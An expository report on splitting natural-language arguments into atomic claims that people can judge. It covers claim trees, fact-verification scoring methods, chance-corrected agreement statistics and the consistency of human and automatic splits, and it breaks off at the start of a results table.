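# Can natural-language arguments be broken into small claims that people judge reliably?

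## Why split an argument into small claims at all?

Decomposition means splitting a text or argument into smaller claims so that people can judge them one at a time. Fact-checkers apply it to news stories, encyclopedia articles and chatbot output. AI safety researchers have proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The arguments in this report are in natural language, meaning ordinary sentences rather than formal logic, so someone has to read them and decide whether they hold.

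Splitting an argument into small claims could replace one judgement that is too hard for anybody with many easy ones, which different people could make. Checking a long text can take a great deal of work. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies "deep research reports", the long surveys of scientific literature that AI agents with web search now write. It notes that verifying a single claim in such a report can take hours, and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. The number of texts adds to the work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematics problems, more than anyone could read in a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript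 and a construction that the other two depended on. A competent person can often confirm a wrong sign by looking at a few lines, provided that someone points to the right ones.

### A small claim tree

Suppose Dana is choosing between two flats, and a friend argues that the one on Mill Road would be cheaper. Drawn as a claim tree, the argument looks like this:

```
The Mill Road flat would cost Dana less per month than the Park Street flat.
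├── Rent at Mill Road is £150 a month lower.
└── Heating would cost about the same in both flats.
    ├── The two flats have the same floor area.
    └── The two flats have the same energy rating.
```

The sentence at the top is the root claim, which is what Dana wants to know. The claims about rent, floor area and energy rating are leaves, which means that nobody splits them further and a judge (whoever gives the verdict) checks each one directly, here by looking at the listings. The claim about heating is between the root and the leaves, because it supports the root claim and is supported by two leaves of its own.

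The tree also contains two steps, which are easy to overlook because the diagram doesn't state them. A step is the inference from a set of smaller claims to the claim they support. The lower step runs from floor area and energy rating to heating costs, and the upper step runs from rent and heating to the total monthly cost. To judge a step, a person supposes that the smaller claims are true and asks whether the larger one follows. The upper step is weak. If Mill Road is far from Dana's office, an extra £200 a month in train fares would make it the more expensive flat, even though every leaf in the tree is true.

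This vocabulary comes largely from Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, which used claim trees in an experiment on arguments about film reviews. The lowest level of each tree contains quotations from the review, so some steps go from a quotation to a claim. Ought also had a second expert add rebuttals, which were further quotations meant to undermine a step.

### What has to hold

Verdicts on the pieces can settle the root claim only if people judge the leaves and steps correctly, and even a short claim can be hard to judge. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check individual sentences from AI-written reports. The reports answered questions that the specialists had posed themselves, in areas where each had published. The researchers hid some sentences whose status they already knew among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden sentences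 correctly. Four in five of the hidden sentences contained planted errors, so the figure mostly reflects how often the specialists caught a mistake, and it may not carry over to texts in which most claims are sound. Still, the specialists scored this low in their own fields, knowing that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Together, the small claims must also mean the same as the original argument. Suppose the friend had told Dana that the rent was £150 lower until March, when an introductory discount runs out, but the leaf in the tree leaves out the time limit. A judge who looks at the listing will correctly accept the leaf, but it will no longer be part of the argument the friend made. Even perfect checking of the claims can't fix this. The same problem can arise when a computer does the checking, as it did for much of OpenAI's mathematics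 release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Those proofs establish the statements written in Lean, but at that point nobody had confirmed that the statements matched the problems as mathematicians had originally posed them.

Finally, the aggregation rule, which turns the separate verdicts into a verdict on the whole argument, has to be right. Ought used a "weakest-link" rule, under which a root claim counts as true only if judges find every step in its tree likely to be valid. Dana's tree, which needs verdicts on three leaves and two steps, shows how much the choice of rule can change the result. If judges accept everything except the upper step, the weakest-link rule rejects the argument, a rule that reports the share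 of accepted pieces gives it 80%, and a rule that counts only the leaves gives it a perfect score. But the weakest-link rule also rejects a sound argument if judges make a single mistaken rejection anywhere in the tree.

Splitting an argument more finely may make each claim easier to judge but also give the splitter more chances to lose a qualification. Huang and colleagues therefore had people judge whole sentences, to avoid noise from badly extracted claims, and labeled a sentence as failing if any part of it failed.

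### Fact verification and AI oversight

Fact verification is one line of work that depends on splitting text into small claims. The usual procedure is to extract short claims from a text, search for evidence on each, and compare the claim with the passages found. FActScore, a well-known example, rates a text by the share of its small claims that a reference source supports. This kind of work mostly checks individual claims and rarely checks whether one claim follows from others, so it suits a biography better than an argument. It also tests only whether a source supports a claim, and a supported claim can still be false. Huang and colleagues make this objection to systems that check a report only against its own citations, since the cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

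The other line of work comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it includes factored cognition and debate. Factored cognition means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer, and during that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. It is an open question which problems such a tree of workers could solve when no member sees more than a small part. In a talk in May 2018, Ought gave multiplication as an easy case, because a large product breaks down into smaller products and a sum. A problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook looked much harder, because a reader who has worked through the earlier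 chapters has built up concepts and instincts, and it is not obvious how to divide those among strangers with 15 minutes each.

Splitting an argument into small claims could help AI safety by letting people supervise a system's reasoning as well as its results. Ought distinguishes training a system by checking the steps of its reasoning from training it by checking only its final outputs. If humans have endorsed every step, a bad outcome can arise only through a chain of steps that each looked acceptable to someone. In a 2018 talk, Ought called this far from a guarantee but a much better starting point. The film-review experiment extended the idea from answering questions to evaluating arguments by showing each judge only one step of a claim tree.

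Debate relies on splitting in a different way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that, for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly, two AI systems argue in short statements before a human judge. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full tree of considerations would include beaches, weather and much else, but the judge sees only the one path that the two systems chose to argue about. The hope is that when both systems are strong debaters, the outcome on that path is good evidence about the whole tree. This depends in part on whether a person can judge the short exchange where the argument stops.

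### Agreement and accuracy

Research on whether people can judge small claims reliably reports both agreement and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same item. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches the right answer.

How often judges agree can differ widely from how often they are right. Suppose two judges each mark 100 claims as supported or unsupported, and give the same verdict on 90. On each of the ten disputed claims, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore 95% if they are right about all 90 claims they agree on, and 5% if they are wrong about all 90. High accuracy guarantees some agreement, but moderate accuracy guarantees very little. Two judges who are each right on 75 claims out of 100 may agree on only 50 if their mistakes never coincide, which is about as often as they would agree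 by flipping coins.

Judges can make the same mistake because they share a misconception or overlook the same missing evidence. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, points out that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do so too, by pushing everyone towards the same superficial reading. Low agreement may mean that the claim is ambiguous, not that the judges were careless.

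Accuracy is what matters for checking an argument, but measuring it requires an answer key. Huang and colleagues made most of theirs by planting errors, so they knew where the faults were. In its experiment, Ought used the verdict of an expert who had read the whole review as the right answer. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about a film review, though "accuracy" there strictly means agreement with a better-informed person.

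### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement has a further problem, which is that judges who pay no attention to the items will still agree some of the time. If both mark nearly everything as supported, they will agree nearly always. Chance-corrected statistics try to subtract this. The most common one for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

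If two judges each label 90% of items "supported", by chance they would both say "supported" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "unsupported" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two judges and estimates chance agreement from their pooled label shares.

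Bennett's S keeps the same structure but assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance. With $k$ labels, chance agreement is simply $1/k$, which gives

$$S = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

With two labels, chance agreement is always 50%, however the judges actually use them. For the same two judges, S is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. Holding raw agreement at 90% and changing only how often each judge says "supported" shows where the two statistics part:

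| Each judge says "supported" | Chance agreement for kappa | Cohen's kappa | Bennett's S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% of the time | 58% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 90% of the time | 82% | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 95% of the time | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.80 |

Results from a real dataset almost exactly match the bottom row. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each chose "agree" for 95% of the pairs they checked and matched on 90.4%. Kappa was −0.011, while PABAK, another name for Bennett's S, was 0.808. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the financial guidance that language models give in India, reported only PABAK for its translation checks, on the grounds that kappa is uninformative when raters approve of almost everything.

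Statisticians have not settled which correction is better. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites Vach and Gerke's point that switching from kappa to Gwet's AC1, another popular substitute, changes the model of chance but does not repair the old estimate. James considers S of limited use because it ignores imbalance between labels.

Low kappas are worth taking seriously when checking arguments, because the aim is usually to catch the few bad claims among many good ones, and S can be high even when judges agree only about the good ones. In the 90% row, each judge rejects ten claims in a hundred, but only five of those are the same. In the 95% row, the judges never reject the same claim, and S is still 0.80. But a low kappa on lopsided data can also occur when judges are very accurate. If the five claims that both judges reject in the 90% row are the only bad ones, each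 judge is right 95% of the time. A kappa of 0.44 in one study and an S of 0.80 in another may therefore describe identical behaviour, and readers need the raw agreement and the share of each label to check whether they do.

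## How is a text split into atomic claims?

An atomic claim is a short statement meant to carry one piece of information that can be true or false by itself. Researchers often call it an "atomic fact", even when it is false. The usual fact-verification procedure, decompose-then-verify, has six stages in its full form. A person, or more often a language model, selects the sentences that evidence could confirm or refute, splits them into atomic claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, looks for evidence, labels the claim, and combines the labels into a score.

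Most later versions build on *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, one of the three, drafted a list of atomic claims for each biography, and human annotators corrected the list. A second group of annotators then labelled each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. Biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 each to check.

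As a formula, the score of a response $y$ is:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in the response, $C$ is the source, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. If Wikipedia supports 21 of a biography's 30 claims, the biography scores 70%. A system's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. The score was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine.

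The label counts show that irrelevant claims stayed in the total, where they lowered the score as much as unsupported ones did. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Excluding the irrelevant claims would have raised its score by almost 14 points, to about 85%.

*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes an automatic way to split a text into claims and check them. A program cuts the text into sentences and, for each one, looks up similar sentences that people have already split. It puts these examples into a prompt, and a language model lists the claims in the new sentence. A search tool then fetches the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim. The program gives a second model the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", then counts the "True" answers.

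This version skips the rewriting stage, so a claim may begin with "His notable film credits", as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE*. That does little harm in a biography, because the search combines the claim with the person's name. In a text about several people, nobody could tell from the claim alone whose credits to look up.

### What FActScore assumes

Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula. Whether the source supports a claim must be "undebatable", every claim must matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies because these consist mostly of specific, objective statements and can cover people of many nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. They chose Wikipedia as the source because it covers people reasonably well and seldom contradicts itself.

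Even under these favourable conditions, the assumptions hold only roughly. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that five were subjective, often because the system had copied an opinion from Wikipedia as if it were a fact. One came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia, and the annotators had made a mistake in three cases.

Wikipedia's own claims also vary in how well they are supported. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check about 150,000 claims from articles about people. About 20% of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article, and about 27% of the claims checked in the main text had no support in the cited sources that the researchers could access. Many of these claims may still be true, since articles often rely on books and paywalled pages. But when a claim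 counts as "supported by Wikipedia", readers may be unable to trace the evidence beyond Wikipedia itself.

The formula gives every claim equal weight, which is its hardest assumption to carry over to arguments. One false claim may leave a conclusion unsupported, while another makes no difference to it. Min and colleagues also warn that the score doesn't suit debatable material, or human writing that is nuanced and includes deliberate or implied deception.

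### What makes a claim atomic?

The phrase "one piece of information" doesn't specify how finely to split a sentence. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about an athlete who was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. This could be one claim, or three about the medal, the venue and the date.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, look for a firmer answer in philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that an atomic fact is either a property of an individual, such as a flat being small, or a relation between individuals, such as a flat being near a station. Wanner and colleagues combine this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, an approach to meaning that treats events as things with properties and relations of their own. Every sentence then reduces to predicates that apply to one thing or to two. *NLI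 under the Microscope* (2025) shows the result for "The juggler performs at a party":

$$\exists x_1 \exists e\,(\text{Juggler}(x_1) \land \text{Perform}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e, x_1) \land \exists x_2\,(\text{Party}(x_2) \land \text{At}(e, x_2)))$$

In words, there is a juggler, there is a performance, the juggler gives the performance, there is a party, and the performance takes place at the party. Each of these five parts can become an atomic claim.

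In the formula, $e$ stands for the same performance throughout, but the separate English sentences "a juggler gave a performance" and "a performance took place at a party" may describe two different performances. A judge who sees the claims one at a time could accept both if a juggler performed in the street and a pianist performed at a party.

Splitting sentences this finely can also produce nonsense. A worked example in a prompt from *CLATTER* (2025) splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five claims, one of which is "the doors are paint". In practice, splitting methods usually stop earlier. Wanner and colleagues ran several methods on a sentence that gave the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, and none divided the date into day, month and year or produced the bare claim that he had died.

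*LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) takes a rule from logic instead. It measures the information in a statement $\phi$ by the share of possible situations in which the statement is true:

$$I(\phi) = -\log_2 \frac{|\text{Cont}(\phi)|}{|W|}$$

A statement carries more information when it holds in fewer possible situations. Extracting a claim from a statement is safe if the claim carries less information than the whole statement. Suppose that A and B can each be true or false, which makes four possible situations. "A and B" holds in one of them and carries 2 bits, while A alone holds in two and carries 1 bit, so extracting A is safe. "A or B" holds in three and carries only about 0.4 bits. Extracting A from it would add information the author didn't assert, so "A or B" has to stay whole.

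By the same reasoning, conditionals, which are common in arguments, shouldn't be split, because logicians usually read "if A then B" as "B, or not A". If Dana's friend says that the rent will rise if the landlord sells, a judge shouldn't see "the rent will rise" as a claim on its own.

Logic is less useful for deciding when to stop splitting a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, consider the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim per state, but the claim about California could be split again into "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They conclude that the search for atomicity has no clear endpoint, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good split.

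The purpose of splitting a text can determine what counts as an atomic claim when logic doesn't. The prompt in *PACE* (2026) defines a claim as atomic if it would be useful as a separate entry in a store of knowledge, and instructs the model to keep details together when they would be weak or incomplete apart. For checking an argument, the equivalent would be a claim that a judge could accept or reject without affecting the rest.

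*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents a Chinese benchmark and starts from Russell's definition. It requires an atomic claim to be indivisible, semantically complete (with enough information to avoid ambiguity or inconsistency with the original), verifiable, and independent of context. Annotators found 4,956 such claims in 500 answers, or about two for each factual sentence.

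### Making each claim stand alone

These four properties can conflict. Making a claim independent of its context requires adding information to it, which may make it divisible again. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates this with a faulty biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. Splitting gives "He was a director", which is true but doesn't identify anyone. Decontextualisation may turn this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The judge now has to check the decade as well, and rejects the claim even though Tarantino was a director.

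Gunjal and Durrett use the term "molecular fact" for a claim with just enough added detail to fix its meaning. Other people share Ann Jansson's name, so a claim about her may need to call her "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer". Her date of birth and club would also identify her, but fewer documents mention those details, so the claim would be harder to confirm. Gunjal and Durrett so prefer the version that fixes the meaning and that the most documents would support. They first ask a language model whether several people or things share the name and what would tell them apart, and then add only that detail.

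They also measured the harm from adding too much detail. After rewriting claims from ChatGPT answers, they had a model write evidence that left out one of the added details, then looked for claims that changed from supported to unsupported. About 4% of all claims changed with the rewriting prompt from SAFE, another checking method, and about 13% with a simpler prompt. They inspected these changes and attributed 44% of them to excess information with the SAFE prompt and 73% with the simpler one. Because the evidence was artificial, the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs with real documents.

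Reversing the order of the stages doesn't remove the conflict. If the splitter decontextualises the whole sentence before splitting it, the added context may be lost or appear as an extra claim after every sentence. Wanner and colleagues therefore do both at once, with a single prompt that produces matching lists of bare claims and decontextualised versions. The checker judges each bare claim and uses the decontextualised version only to understand what the claim is about. A human judge could work the same way, with the claim in bold and its context in grey. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a related safeguard that checks every piece a second time with the entire original claim in view.

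A claim can also look complete when it isn't. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith defends government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out that context, so if a search finds him opposing regulation of AI, the checker will reject the claim. By contrast, a sentence saying that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's favour is clear without the court's name, because only one court fits.

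So they check each claim twice, once as written and once with as much context as possible, rather than asking people whether it has enough context. If the verdict changes, they count the missing context as a fault. They warn that comparing verdicts isn't enough when the reasons for a verdict also matter. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence calling Miller the architect of an immigration policy, but a page about a man who designs buildings would support it for the wrong reason.

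### Selection, search and scoring after FActScore

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended decompose-then-verify beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of relying on one fixed source, as *HalluLens* (2025) explains. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE keeps FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged and adds two stages, one to replace vague references and one to remove irrelevant claims. They object that the relevance stage also removes claims worth checking, and that items such as "3.2 is a number" remain after the stage that replaces vague references.

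Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. Each one describes a single event or state, together with any time, place or other detail needed to identify it. The model's input includes up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so it can resolve pronouns. The method does not require claims to be strictly atomic, because some sentences lose their point when divided. An example is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Three human raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The setup favoured VeriScore, since the raters had to choose the list with less unverifiable content, and the researchers had switched off SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

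VeriScore also changed the scoring. Under FActScore, a system can score well by saying little, because a response with three safe claims can score 100%. VeriScore, following SAFE, adds recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target. VeriScore's target is the typical number of claims in responses of that kind. If a response contains ten claims, eight of them supported, and the target is 16, precision is 80%, recall is 50%, and the combined score (their harmonic mean) is about 62%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this score as its main measure and runs the stages with GPT-5.

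VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Most claims get this label because the search found too little evidence. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results. The annotators found 55% supported and under 3% contradicted, and the results were inconclusive for the remaining 42%.

Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson propose, adds a stage for ambiguity. For example, a sentence stating that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B could mean that each company made both advances or that each made one. Claimify uses a language model to judge whether readers of the context would probably agree on one reading. If not, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It also puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity]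 has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a judge can see what it added. Discarding unclear sentences makes sense for scoring a chatbot, but an argument's conclusion may depend on a discarded sentence.

Selecting which sentences to check can also remove the reasoning. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to questions about videos. It keeps sentences that describe something visible or audible and drops those that draw a conclusion, such as one beginning with "Therefore". This is a reasonable way to test whether an answer cites its sources correctly, but it leaves the answer's reasoning steps unchecked.

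Some recent methods try to keep the connections between claims. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have the model list relations such as cause, time, attribution and negation before it splits a sentence, and tell it to preserve them. They also train the model to split sentences to the level of detail that suits the program that will check the claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes a method with the same aim, which repeatedly splits claims in two as long as this raises the checking program's confidence. Both methods choose the level of detail to suit a program, so it may not suit people judging the claims.

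*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps details attached to the claim but scores them separately. It splits a sentence giving France's population in 2026, excluding overseas departments, into a core claim about the population and two qualifiers, one for the date and one for the exclusion. If only the date is wrong, the sentence scores two thirds, whereas VeriScore would treat it as one claim and score it zero.

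Language models now do basic splitting well, at least on factual text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand. They found that one misstated the original response and that the extraction had missed only three claims. Because they checked only individual claims, a list could pass their check and still lose the connections between claims.

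### One sentence at three granularities

Suppose Dana's friend also tells her, "The landlord cut the Mill Road rent in January 2026, probably because the flat had been empty all autumn." The sentence contains a date, a cause and a hedge.

| Granularity | Atomic claims | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | (1) The landlord cut the Mill Road rent in January 2026, probably because the flat had been empty all autumn. | Date, cause and hedge | Nothing |
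| Medium | (1) The landlord cut the Mill Road rent in January 2026. (2) The Mill Road flat was empty throughout autumn [2025]. (3) The landlord probably cut the Mill Road rent because the flat had been empty. | Date, cause and hedge | Any doubt about whether the flat was empty |
| Fine | (1) The landlord cut the Mill Road rent. (2) The landlord cut the Mill Road rent in January. (3) The landlord cut the Mill Road rent in 2026. (4) The Mill Road flat was empty. (5) The Mill Road flat was empty in autumn. | Month and year, separately | Cause, hedge, and the link between month and year |

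The coarse version is faithful, but the judge has to check everything at once. If the landlord cut the rent in December, the whole claim fails, and a reader can't tell why from the verdict alone.

The medium version separates the date from the cause but repeats some content. If the landlord never cut the rent, claims 1 and 3 are both false, and a score based on the share of supported claims counts one mistake twice. The splitter also had to interpret "probably". Claim 2 is based on the reading that the friend knew the flat was empty and guessed only at the landlord's motive, but the friend may have guessed at both.

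Some methods would lose the causal link by design. *CREDENCE* (2026) prompts a model to split "A because B" into two claims, A and B. The prompt also instructs the model to preserve reporting verbs, and an automatic check looks for words such as "claimed" and "alleged". "Probably" isn't a reporting verb, so it could disappear unnoticed. Neo-Davidsonian analysis could keep the causal link as a relation between two events. "Probably" is harder to represent, because it describes how sure the friend is and not a property of the flat, the landlord or the rent cut.

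Each claim in the fine version is easy to check, but all five can be true even when the friend is wrong. The landlord might have cut the rent in January 2024 and again in June 2026, making claims 2 and 3 both true. Or the friend might be right about the January date but wrong about the reason, which could be a leaking roof. To know whether the rent will stay low after she moves in, Dana needs the reason, and none of the five claims includes it.

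## Would two people split the same text the same way?

Splitting a text requires choices that the instructions rarely settle, such as whether "in January 2026" is one detail or two. If two people choose differently, their judges will check different claims, and the final verdicts may differ even when every judge is careful. On plain factual sentences, people and language models tend to produce similar claims, but the number of claims often differs. The evidence on whether two people would agree is mostly indirect, because researchers usually compare people with a model or ask people to grade a model's split.

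### Human and automatic splits

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) used 94 ChatGPT answers to build a dataset for testing automatic fact-checkers. ChatGPT split the answers into claims, and then ten annotators corrected its lists. The annotators ranged from master's students to professors and knew fact-checking well. In each pair of annotators, both people worked alone, then discussed their disagreements until they had a single version.

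The answers contained 277 sentences worth checking. In 66 of them (24%), the annotators' version had a different number of claims from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had split more finely than the annotators in 48 and less finely in 18. In the other 211 sentences, which produced 521 claims, the number of claims matched and the wording was close. The average word overlap was 0.88, where 1 means the same words, and the average edit distance was 0.11, where 0 means identical text.

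Two people working independently would probably differ more than this. The annotators started from ChatGPT's list, and it is easier to leave an acceptable split alone than to think of another. The comparison also uses the version each pair agreed on, so it doesn't show how often the two members differed before they talked.

Word overlap can also miss small but important changes of meaning. "The Mill Road flat was empty in autumn" and "The Mill Road flat was probably empty in autumn" share eight of nine words, an overlap of 0.89. A judge with incomplete evidence might still reject the first and accept the second. Counting claims can also be misleading, since two people may each find three claims in a sentence while one leaves out the date and the other the cause.

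Wang and colleagues call "atomic" subjective and ambiguous. Their example is a sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and "as such" does not have a king. A checker could treat this as one claim or as two, one about the monarchy and one about the king. Both smaller claims were true while Elizabeth II was on the throne. The reasoning was wrong even then, because a constitutional monarchy can have a king. A judge would notice the error only if the split kept "as such".

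Whether people split text more finely than models seems to depend on what they want the claims for. Wanner and colleagues, who based a splitting method on Russell's idea of an atomic fact, split two sentences by hand, and the automatic methods missed many of the claims they listed. One sentence said that Alfred Hitchcock's films continue to captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. Pairing each verb with each group gives four claims, and no automatic method listed all four. The *Factcheck-Bench* annotators wanted claims they could look up, and when their splits differed from ChatGPT's, they usually had fewer claims.

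### Grading a finished split

Another approach is to show people a finished split and ask whether it is any good. Three of the researchers behind *Distill and Align Decomposition* graded splits of 25 chatbot answers, made by four different methods, without knowing which method had produced which split. There were 429 sentences in total. For each one, Magomere and colleagues gave yes-or-no grades for five qualities:

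| Quality | What the graders asked | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Does the list avoid repeating the same fact? | 92.9% | 0.88 |
| Verifiability | Could someone check the claim against a reliable source? | 81.9% | 0.7 |
| Clarity | Is the claim clear by itself, and not trivial? | 81.2% | 0.7 |
| Completeness | Does the list cover every checkable fact in the sentence? | 80.8% | 0.5 |
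| Coherence | Does the claim keep the meaning of the sentence? | 73.6% | 0.5 |

Three graders flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, so these figures are fairly high. But the graders agreed least often about coherence, meaning whether a claim is faithful to the original sentence. This is a serious weakness for checking arguments, because judging an unfaithful claim does little to test the argument someone made. Completeness has the same kappa as coherence despite higher raw agreement, because the graders' answers on completeness were more skewed toward one answer.

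The grading instructions may have caused some of the disagreement about coherence. They required graders to reject a claim that removed information from the sentence, but they also included "The Fed raised interest rates in March" as a faithful simplification of a sentence that stated the size of the rise. Graders could therefore reject this claim by applying the rule literally or accept it by following the example. The instructions also required the split to preserve relationships such as causes and conditions, which is hard to check when grading one claim at a time.

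Two researchers checked 410 claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* and found far fewer problems. One claim was unfaithful, and another 13 were accurate but couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. The researchers reported a single set of results and didn't report how often they agreed.

The results may differ partly because the studies defined "faithful" differently. The two researchers asked only whether a claim was correct according to the original answer, so a split could pass even if it dropped the landlord's probable reason for the rent cut. Under Magomere and colleagues' instructions, that omission would count as a fault. The studies also graded different splitting methods, which may explain some of the difference.

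Checks like these can catch a wrong date, an unclear pronoun or a missing fact, but they can't show whether the graders would have split the text the same way. The coarse and medium versions of the sentence about the rent cut might both pass, although the coarse version gives the judge one claim and the medium version gives three.

In both studies, the graders were also co-authors. They already knew what counted as a good claim and had probably discussed it at length, so people from outside the project might well agree less. Magomere and colleagues hid the names of the methods, which makes it harder for graders to favour their own method but doesn't remove their shared understanding of a good claim.

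In *CREDENCE*, five annotators compared two splits of the same sentence and chose the one that was more faithful and more useful for fact-checking. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 on the sentences that several of them judged. This is weak evidence that people share some sense of what makes a split better, because the paper doesn't give the number of shared sentences, and it can't have been large. The annotators recorded 121 decisions on 82 pairs, so more than half the pairs must have had only one judge.

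The test compared two automatic measures to see which came closer to human preferences. Both measures compare a split with a reference split, one by shared words and the other by similarity of meaning. The annotators agreed with the meaning-based measure on 45 pairs and with the word-based one on 34, with three ties. This difference could be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether either measure could replace people in judging which of two splits is better.

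### One text, several scores

Differences between splits would matter little if the final score stayed the same. Suppose Dana's friend says, "The Mill Road flat has two bedrooms and a new boiler." The flat does have two bedrooms, but the boiler is old. A judge who never makes a mistake could still arrive at four different scores:

| Atomic claims | Share supported |
|---|---|
| (1) The flat has two bedrooms and a new boiler. | 0% |
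| (1) The flat has two bedrooms. (2) The flat has a new boiler. (3) The boiler is new. | 33% |
| (1) The flat has two bedrooms. (2) The flat has a new boiler. | 50% |
| (1) The flat has two bedrooms. (2) The flat has a boiler. (3) The boiler is new. | 67% |

The second and fourth rows both have three claims, but the second counts the mistake twice and the fourth counts the existence of a boiler as a correct claim. So the number of claims isn't enough to predict the score. A weakest-link rule would avoid this particular problem because it rejects the friend's statement under all four splits.

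Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on 6,000 existing biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people. They split each biography in seven ways. Five of the methods prompted a language model with an instruction and some worked examples. A sixth also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The seventh, based on a program called PredPatt, extracted claims from the grammatical analysis by rule and used a language model only to turn the results into readable sentences. The same automatic checker then compared every claim with Wikipedia.

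To see which splits were good, the researchers also asked the checker whether the original sentence supported each claim. They called the resulting measure DecompScore. For a splitting method $D$ and a set of texts $Y$, it is:

$$\text{DecompScore}(D) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \sum_{a \in D(y)} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by its original sentence}]$$

Here $D(y)$ is the list of claims that the method extracts from text $y$. If a method extracts 30 claims from a biography and the original sentences support 28 of them, that biography scores 28. DecompScore is the average of these scores across texts, whereas FActScore is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

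| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Claims faithful to the sentence | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
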